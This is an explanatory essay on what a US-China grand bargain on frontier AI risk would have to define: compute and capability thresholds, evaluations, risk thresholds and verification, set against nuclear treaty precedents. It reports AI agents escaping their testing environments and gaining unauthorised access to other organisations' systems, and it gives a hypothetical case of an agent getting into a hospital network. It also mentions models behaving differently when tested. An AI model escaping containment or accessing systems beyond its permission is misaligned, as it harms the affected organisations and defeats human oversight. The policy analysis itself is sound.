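# A Grand Bargain on Frontier AI Risk: What Would Have to Be Defined

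## What is a grand bargain on frontier AI risk, and how much of one exists?

A grand bargain on frontier AI is a package agreement in which states accept obligations on the most capable AI systems in exchange for benefits such as access to the technology or its chips, or a rival's promise to accept the same limits. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The idea stems from a worry that these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could act outside their operators' control, and that no country can keep such harms out.

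As of late November 2026, no grand bargain on frontier AI risk exists. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have talked on and off since May 2024 and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Most commentary reasonably attributes the lack of further progress to rivalry and distrust. But even if both governments wanted a deal, they would still have to define which models it covers, how to test them and how much danger is too much, and they have no written shared answer to any of these questions.

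### The nuclear precedent

The model most people have in mind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to make or acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help from the countries that already had it, and a commitment, which falls most heavily on the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

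In a bargain, unlike a ban, each promise is made in return for another. In the nuclear case, a government could tell its parliament that it had given up a bomb it might never have built and gained reactors it wanted.

The treaty was more precise in some places than in others, though. It defined a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which clearly identified five countries. The disarmament clause sets no date, number of warheads or test of good faith, and states without nuclear weapons have complained about it for half a century. The wording is only partly to blame. The nuclear powers wanted to keep their arsenals, and a clause with numbers in it might have stopped them from signing. Still, a state that accuses another of breaking the treaty can support a charge of hiding plutonium much more easily than a charge of negotiating in bad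 faith.

The same trade has already come up in arguments about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 against safety measures that turn into "instruments of denial of technology", and interpreted the remark as a criticism of American export controls on advanced chips. Pakistan's warning restates the peaceful-technology half of the nuclear deal, although Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty.

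One weakness of the analogy is that a dangerous new AI capability is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Seismographs on other continents record a nuclear test, but a model that has just become able to hack into power stations gives no outward sign, and even the company that trained it may not know.

"Grand bargain" also has a domestic meaning. In *Foreign Affairs*, Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins proposed one between the US government and the American technology industry. Washington could write such a deal into law and take a company that broke it to court, a remedy with no real equivalent between great powers. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media argued that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules work on its own model companies, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends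 on Cooperation* (2026). One post is thin evidence of Beijing's position, but it suggests that a domestic bargain might be one condition for an international one.

### From a model to a verdict

An international agreement would require answering a series of questions about each model, and people who work on AI safety have a term for nearly every one. Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron in a country that has signed a treaty. Heron and all the figures about it are invented.

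The easiest way to decide whether the treaty applies to Heron is by the model's scale, which is commonly measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. If the treaty sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and training Heron took 3 × 10^26, the treaty applies. It also matters whether the company plans to publish Heron's trained parameters, called weights. Publishing them would make Heron an *open-weight model*, which anyone with the hardware can run or modify, and the company could not later undo the release.

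Then somebody has to test what Heron can do. Such a test is called a *capability evaluation*, and here it mainly covers abilities that could cause severe harm. Suppose the testers set Heron 100 hacking exercises. With a plain request for each, it solves 12. The testers then put it in a *harness*, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and spend two weeks improving the prompts. Now it solves 47. This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*. Because the model itself didn't change, a score means little without an account of the effort behind it. Heron may also show *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises it is being tested, and behave differently from how it would in use.

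A score has legal consequences only when someone compares it with a *capability threshold*, a stated level of a dangerous ability at which an obligation begins. For biological weapons, the usual measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the best other means they have. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the internet and textbooks, and 25% complete it with Heron's help. Heron has crossed the threshold if the negotiators wrote "doubles the success rate", but not if they wrote "adds 20 percentage points".

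If they wrote "doubles", the company must now adopt *safeguards*, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. It might train Heron to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, and protect the weights from theft. A *safety standard* sets which safeguards the company must adopt and how well they must work. It is a written requirement on how developers build, test, secure or release models, and an inspector can check developers against it.

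Someone must still judge whether the remaining danger is acceptable. *Risk assessment* is the reasoning from evidence about capabilities, safeguards and threats to an estimate of harm and a decision. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would attempt a mass-casualty attack with a biological agent, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success by other means, and that Heron multiplies the chance by 2.5, as it did in the trial, to 1 in 40,000. Without safeguards Heron then adds

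1,000 × (1/40,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.015

successful attacks a year. If the safeguards deny its help to 90% of these people, the figure falls to 0.0015. If they deny it to 95%, the figure is 0.00075. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. Let the treaty's limit be one additional attack in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year. Heron fails at 90% and passes at 95%. It is hard to believe that anyone could measure how well safeguards hold against determined attackers to within five points, and the 1,000 attackers are a guess as well, as is the assumption that a trial with novices carries over to real attempts. The company would nevertheless have to set out its side in some form, probably a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

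Each of these steps also needs *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A rival government will want to know that the company reported its training computation honestly, that the testers tried hard, and that the safeguards in the file are the ones in the product. Early mistakes do more damage than late ones. If Heron's makers can report the training run so that it falls below the compute threshold, nobody tests the model, and even the most careful definition of uplift is never applied.

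### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint text. Afterwards, the American side spoke about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side spoke about American restrictions on China's technology sector.

That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest thing the two countries have put in writing on AI, because it concerns only one kind of decision, which very few people in either country can make. It does not apply to the models that companies train and release, and the two leaders included no way to verify it.

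The subject returned under Donald Trump with his state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). The visit also produced a Board of Trade, a standing body for bargaining over "non-sensitive goods". On one reading, in an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, that phrase excludes advanced chips and AI. This was a poor start for anyone hoping for a package deal because, according to Roytburg, looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he came to Washington in September.

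The dialogue took four months to begin. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in a single sentence that gives no details. This was the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the plan in July. China's commerce ministry called it their first dialogue on AI, although they had held talks in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said the American side had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

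Trump and Xi took up that proposal at their Washington summit on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, as reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described the same two steps in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" throughout, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The different names would do no harm if they shared a definition, but neither government gave one. The public record consists of one summary from each government and no signed text.

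The step closest to the chain in the Heron example came in the first half of November, when Bessent said that Washington expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This at least concerns frontier models, whereas the Lima statement concerned the conduct of heads of state. The exchange might also be useful. If each government knew how the other's testers build a harness and how long they spend on elicitation, both could begin to understand why one laboratory reports 12 and another 47. But a government can exchange practices without promising to test anything, and so far only the American side has described this agenda in public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's summary listed no such areas of work.

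### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout also reported that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough and Washington had not yet published its own readout.

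The more specific claims came afterwards, when Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. As reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gave two rules that differ in scope. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and the second is that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A ship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot plainly breaks the first rule but arguably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text to show which version the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans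 in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Trump went further on the same day and told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a real change from a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, but notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Only days before, in Shenzhen, Trump had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he objects to a world regulator but not to a deal between two presidents, though they may not reflect a consistent position.

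By 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue session due that month, according to EconoTimes, and neither AsiaOne nor KJZZ mentions one in reporting on the summit. The session may have taken place without publicity, or the leaders' meeting may have replaced it. No published result has come to light.

### How far this is from a bargain

The nuclear treaty is a fair comparison, and its most striking difference from what the US and China have agreed is that it was an exchange. Each government has agreed to talk and to set up a channel for warnings, but neither has accepted a limit on any model or given the other anything in return for one. Access to chips would be the most natural thing to trade, yet the two countries moved further apart on it. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote use of some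 advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected, as Global Times reported. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That separation may well protect the understanding from the next dispute over chips, but it also means that Washington is keeping apart the issues that a package deal would join.

Small steps can come first. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. A channel that stops a runaway AI agent from looking like an act of war would be worth having even if no further agreement followed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, but according to EconoTimes he has also said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

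Even the small steps lack definitions. Neither government has said in public what counts as an incident, who would answer the call or what should happen next. The dialogue is about the risks of "AI" or "SI", but no public text defines either word by an amount of computation, a measured ability or a list of models, so it is impossible to say whether the talks would cover Heron, or whether they would cover every chatbot. Trump has not said what his guardrails would apply to. Bessent's best practices for testing do not specify how hard the testers must try before a government may report that a model is safe, which is the point that would matter most in a dispute. On the invented figures above, an American official could announce that Heron solves 12 exercises in 100, a Chinese laboratory could get 47 from the same weights, and nothing the two governments have published would help anyone decide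 which of them had tested it properly.

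## What would each side give, and which terms would the text have to define?

How much an AI agreement has to define depends on what its parties trade. If the United States promised only not to use AI to weaken the Communist Party's hold on power, the text would need hardly any technical terms. If it promised to stop a training run whenever the model looked too dangerous, the text would need almost everything in the Heron example. Researchers and campaigners have proposed deals at both extremes and several in between.

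### Six designs

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue for a deal between the United States and China alone. They expect China to build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, because export controls on chips delay it without stopping it. They want the United States to reassure China's leaders that it does not mean to destabilise them. They argue that leaders who no longer saw American AI as a threat to their survival would have more room to take precautions, and that the two governments could then agree on guardrails against catastrophe. Each would check the other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner name few specific limits, so the text could be short, but reassurance is hard to put into a clause. For example, Beijing could see an ordinary American chatbot as subversive if it told Chinese users about the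 Tiananmen killings.

Beijing has asked for chips. A "chips for safety" exchange would meet that request, with the United States easing its export controls on advanced AI chips and China committing to stronger safety measures. The clearest description of this exchange comes from an opponent, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recalls that the Americans brought technical experts on extreme risks to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

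The two sides' concessions are badly matched. Customs officers can count chips, and nobody will get them back once they are in a Chinese data centre. A "stronger safety measure" is a promise about conduct for years to come, and it means little until the text defines what it must be stronger than. The text would also have to define which chips are on offer. The best one that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An offer of more H200s might not win much in return.

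Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which companies may develop a model only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and how the company governs itself. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Each state would submit its own companies to this oversight in return for the same oversight of other states' companies. That exchange is worthwhile if, as the paper argues, competition between states otherwise leads them to neglect safety. The treaty would have to define "unacceptable", because the definition would largely determine when the network could pause development.

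The most drastic design is a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes postponing AI that is much smarter than people at everything, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that other states might later join. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

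The limit is lower than it may sound. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Heron took 300 times what the halt would allow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states would give up a great deal. They would forgo benefits from better AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections would expose some secrets, and industry and the financial markets would lose money. In return, every other state would accept the same restraint, which Scher and colleagues consider the only way to avoid a substantial risk of human extinction. Reluctant states could also receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could face sanctions if they still refused.

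Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, wants to put as little as possible into binding law. His paper for ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, borrows from the regulation of banks after 2008, when governments agreed on extra rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. His binding rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models above a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP that have also demonstrated capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". As worded, the second condition would cover the first model to far exceed its predecessors, but perhaps not a rival's equally dangerous model a year later, which by then would only match the state of the art.

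Stauffacher pairs the core with access to the technology because 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. He doubts that most nations would accept limits that seem meant to stop them from catching up with the leaders.

All these designs eventually need Washington and Beijing to take part. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that other countries start without them. In their commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing before deployment and independent audits. The bargain would therefore be between governments and companies, with companies accepting these terms in exchange for access to customers. Leicht, in *How AI Safety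 Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this sort of pursuit of leverage over the great powers unrealistic.

A condition on sales can also come too late, because it takes effect when a company wants to sell and some harm happens earlier. According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments in 2026 and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A rule that required more testing before sale would not by itself have prevented accidents that happened during testing.

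| Design | Who signs | What changes hands | Terms that carry the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance deal | United States and China | American reassurance for Chinese precautions; guardrails on both sides | Interference; guardrail; use of computing power |
| Chips for safety | United States and China | Looser export controls for safety measures | Chip performance; "stronger" measures |
| Conditional treaty | As many states as possible | Audits and possible pauses, the same for all | Compute threshold; audit standard; unacceptable risk |
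| Halt | United States and China first, then everyone | Large training runs and some research, given up by all | Training FLOP; AI chip; forbidden research |
| Narrow core with access | As many states as possible | Limits on extreme risks for access to the technology | 10^26–10^27 FLOP; frontier capability; access |
| Conditional market access | Middle powers, with companies as counterparties | Tests and audits for customers | Adequate test; independent auditor |

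### Paying for safety without spreading the danger

The positive half of the trade is usually called benefit sharing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues define it in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort the possible benefits into resources for building AI (computing power, data, trained people), access to finished systems, and money. They note that a leading state could make these benefits conditional on adopting common safety rules, and that condition turns benefit sharing from aid into a bargain.

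One objection to trading access to AI models is that the market already provides it. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling. This objection has weakened because governments can trade access that they are able to withhold, and they are gaining more control over it. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes how American authorities now use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom, and how China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limited to approved users.

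The text would have to define access. It could mean the newest model on the day of its release or one that is two years old. It could include help with finding security flaws, which would be useful to both hospitals and criminals. Above all, the recipient will ask who can switch it off. The research group Forethought considers a trade in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and the United States keeps giving them frontier AI. It worries that Washington might change its mind once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allies, and it relays a proposal to let the allies destroy American data centres if that happened. Proponents of this remedy evidently don't expect an ordinary clause to hold. Stauffacher has a similar worry on a smaller scale. He says that much of the Global South regards the peaceful-technology promise in the nuclear treaty as under-delivered,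 and that access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

Computing power looks easier to define, since one can count it, but whether it is a safe gift depends on the rest of the treaty. Suppose a country receives the use of 10,000 AI chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice. These are round, invented figures. In one day the chips perform

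10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The donated chips would pass the MIRI limit in three days but would need more than nine months to reach the bottom of Stauffacher's range. His design treats the gift as development aid, but under a halt the same chips would be enough to break the treaty within a week unless someone monitored how they were used.

Money is the benefit least likely to spread a dangerous capability. Access to a model that stays on its developer's servers is riskier, though the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off. Published weights cannot be recalled, yet Stauffacher wants development banks to pay for public goods that include open models. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model already available, was less reliable than American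 models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. Clare and colleagues think that sharing defensive applications, such as cybersecurity tools, carries less risk. But someone must still test that a defensive tool is not useful for attack, so a clause about benefits can need the same capability evaluations as a clause about limits.

### The clauses every design needs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks a deal between Trump and Xi would be "like a one-page document", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The promises might well fit on a page. The definitions would not, because all six designs have to settle at least these points:

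- which models, chips or activities the agreement covers, and how to count computation where it matters;
- who has to comply, and which government answers for a company that trains a model in one country on chips it rents in another;
- what they must do or stop doing, and from what date;
- what they get for it, in what quantity, and whether they keep it if the other side stops performing;
- what evidence each party shows the others;
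- what counts as a breach, and what the injured party may then do;
- who can change the numbers. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold, and another pair of researchers would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

Capability thresholds and their testing rules belong only in designs where permission depends on what a model can do. These are the conditional treaty, the narrow core, the market-access rule and, if China promises testing, the chips-for-safety design. The conditional treaty also needs a risk threshold, so that the institutes that can order a pause have agreed grounds for doing so.

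The text also has to assign the burden of proof, which could matter more than the choice of test. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe, so inconclusive results will be common. The researchers in their review disagree about what should have to be proved. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to supply affirmative evidence of safety. An inconclusive trial would let Heron go ahead if the testers had to prove danger, but would stop it if the company had to prove safety.

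A halt avoids most of this. Nobody may train Heron at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors don't need to check whether it solves 12 exercises or 47. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

In return, the text must define other terms much more strictly. Better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable every year, so a limit on computation becomes less effective unless the parties also restrict research. The text must then define "research that advances toward superintelligence" as a legal category, which is hard because an engineer who finds a way to run a translation model on a phone with less computation may also have found a way to train a larger model with less. Inspectors must also distinguish running existing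 models, which the halt allows, from training new ones. Much of today's training consists of having a model attempt problems repeatedly, which looks a lot like ordinary use from outside.

A halt would still need capability tests in two places. First, it would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", a phrase from 2025. By May 2026, as Singer notes, models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, so the text of a halt signed today would have to specify whether such models count as safe applications. Second, the halt is meant to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, and someone will have to judge when that is, which can't be done by counting FLOP. A halt therefore postpones the hardest definition, perhaps by decades, though its supporters would reply that the science needs that long.

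### The case against a comprehensive deal

Singer rejects trading chips for safety, and he calls a grand bargain that brings a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Kyle Chan's "very, very unlikely" concerns only whether a bargain is realistic. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan has further developed the argument about desirability. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that safety is complex and keeps changing, and that a country working on it as a "half-hearted concession" to a rival will not solve it. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want from the talks.

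Sheehan's objection is more convincing when a promise is vague than when compliance can be measured. A government that doesn't believe in the risk can set up a safety office, publish reports and learn very little, but a country that stays below 10^24 FLOP has kept its promise, however reluctantly. The objection therefore applies much more to chips for safety than to the halt. It also applies to the conditional treaty to the extent that good audits need willing companies.

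Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, has a different worry about package deals. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, she wants AI safety kept separate from tariffs and chip access, so that a trade dispute can't end the safety measures too. Stauffacher says that no binding regime will come about unless it offers access in exchange. The two views needn't conflict, because Thorbecke is writing about two rivals that already have the technology and would both suffer from an AI disaster, while Stauffacher is writing mostly about countries that don't have it and have little reason to sign without getting something in return.

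Each power also suspects that a deal would help the other. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept", by which Beijing means measures like the American chip controls. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September, Chinese state media described it as a ploy to delay China's AI. Trump rejected the idea because, he said, "We're leading China in AI", and he wanted to keep it that way. Bessent has since called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

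Which side's fear is justified depends partly on how the text is drafted. An estimate in Hindustan Times puts China's computing power at one-seventh of America's. A flat limit on each training run would hurt the leader more, because it could no longer use most of its extra chips to train a better model, and Scher and colleagues accept that their halt would cede the American lead. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would instead keep the gap at seven to one. A slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would have a similar effect, and Amodei had also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China, so Beijing had some basis for its suspicion.

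Supporters of a deal answer that the lead is worth less than Washington thinks. Brundage and Werner expect it to shrink because each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold gain in performance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they estimate that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. They use these estimates to argue for a global agreement, though a sceptic could use them to argue against ever stopping.

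The Indian Express argues that competition with one another keeps both companies and countries from slowing down, and concludes that limits on development are unlikely. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a similar case against a conditional slowdown, and asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Both are probably right about the present. But the standard reason for a binding agreement is that everyone would prefer restraint and nobody can risk going first. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replies that nobody could verify China's compliance, but his objection is about inspection rather than the terms of the trade.

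Political conditions could also change quickly. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told The Economist, in the article Hindustan Times carried, that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". Scher and colleagues want a text ready for such a moment. This seems the best reason to work on definitions for a deal few people expect, because governments negotiating in the weeks after a disaster will use whatever wording already exists.

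### Would parallel action escape the problem?

Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. They would exchange warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, similarly recommends technical exchanges without binding commitments or reciprocal concessions. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

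Parallel action can begin without shared definitions. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and according to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to what his company had found. Both did this without a treaty specifying what to measure. This is only one remark about one laboratory, though, and the comparison was possible only because both had results. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year.

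Two countries acting in parallel can do without most of the list above. They do not need a common list of covered models, a shared risk threshold or a definition of breach, because neither owes the other anything and each may decide for itself how much danger is too much. They still need a common way to describe a test. Sheehan hopes that each side will learn through dialogue whether the other has thought seriously about a risk, but they would learn very little from a score alone, as with Heron's 12 and 47. Sheehan's rule of thumb also assumes that both sides could agree on what "25 percent safer" means. Singer asks for "baseline standards" for testing, which is already a step towards shared definitions, and The Indian Express suggests that common methods could lead to an agreed threshold for offensive cyber capabilities.

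The text would also have to define "serious", because the alert channel is meant for "serious" AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose an agent at a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment and spends ten minutes inside an American hospital's network before the engineers shut it down. Nobody is hurt. Beijing has no reason to call if "serious" means harm to people, but it should call at once if the word means unauthorised access to critical infrastructure. Under the second definition, an American analyst who finds the traces before Beijing calls will want to know why it didn't report the incident.

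## How did earlier treaties turn a danger into something measurable?

Older treaties are full of words like "serious", which diplomats can agree on because each side may interpret them as it likes. The treaties that inspectors could apply relied on a number or a list, though it wasn't always a good one or written in the treaty itself. Nuclear inspectors measure material in kilograms, the test ban limited the size of explosions, the chemical treaty lists substances, and the ozone treaty weights each gas by the damage it does.

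### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a working figure, the "significant quantity", to fill a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not specify how much missing plutonium should cause alarm. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 percent of that isotope.

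The 8-kilogram figure sets how much plutonium must not disappear between inspections. It doesn't limit how much a state may own, and Japan legally owns tonnes. The agency pairs the figure with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal more often than a stock of fresh reactor fuel. They only have to establish whether 8 kilograms are missing, without judging whether a government is planning a bomb.

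It can be difficult to tell by measurement whether a significant quantity of plutonium is missing. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1% (both figures are invented). The error could be as much as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and the plant's records.

Critics think 8 kilograms is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6, and the agency's figure already allows for losses in manufacturing. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). Moore points out that if the agency halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. The figure depends on how much inspection member states will fund as well as how much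 material a bomb requires.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It capped underground nuclear tests at a yield of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied to the size of the explosion, regardless of what the weapon contained.

The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining. A delegation member recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the negotiators left the number for the two leaders to settle. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the offer overnight because the defence secretary insisted on 150. They think the higher figure won because it hardly disturbed the American weapons programme. Foreign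 seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The limit took effect only in the spring of 1976, and the United States used the delay to test new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done much the same.

Analysts estimate the size of a distant explosion from the seismic waves it sends through the Earth, using the formula

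M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier explosions of known size. The American constants came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock far below the surface absorbs much of the energy. Under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan the rock is cold and carries the waves well, so the same bomb gives a larger signal. The bias correction has to allow for this. Without one, the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

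Random error remains after any correction. In the 1970s American officials put the overall uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings from a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Errors this large make a single breach hard to prove. Suppose Moscow had secretly tested at 200 kilotons, and Washington would accuse it only if the reading exceeded 300, which would happen in one of 40 legal 150-kiloton tests. The illegal test would exceed 300 only about one time in eight. If the uncertainty were a factor of 1.3, the same one-in-40 standard would lower the threshold to 195 kilotons, and the illegal test would exceed it more often than not.

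A 14-year argument followed. In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. A year later its scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting for bias, but to be safe it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Using these estimates, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sided with the sceptics, arguing that the treaty was basically unverifiable because a 150-kiloton test would occasionally register as 300. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed the high estimates to geology and called the claims of cheating incorrect.

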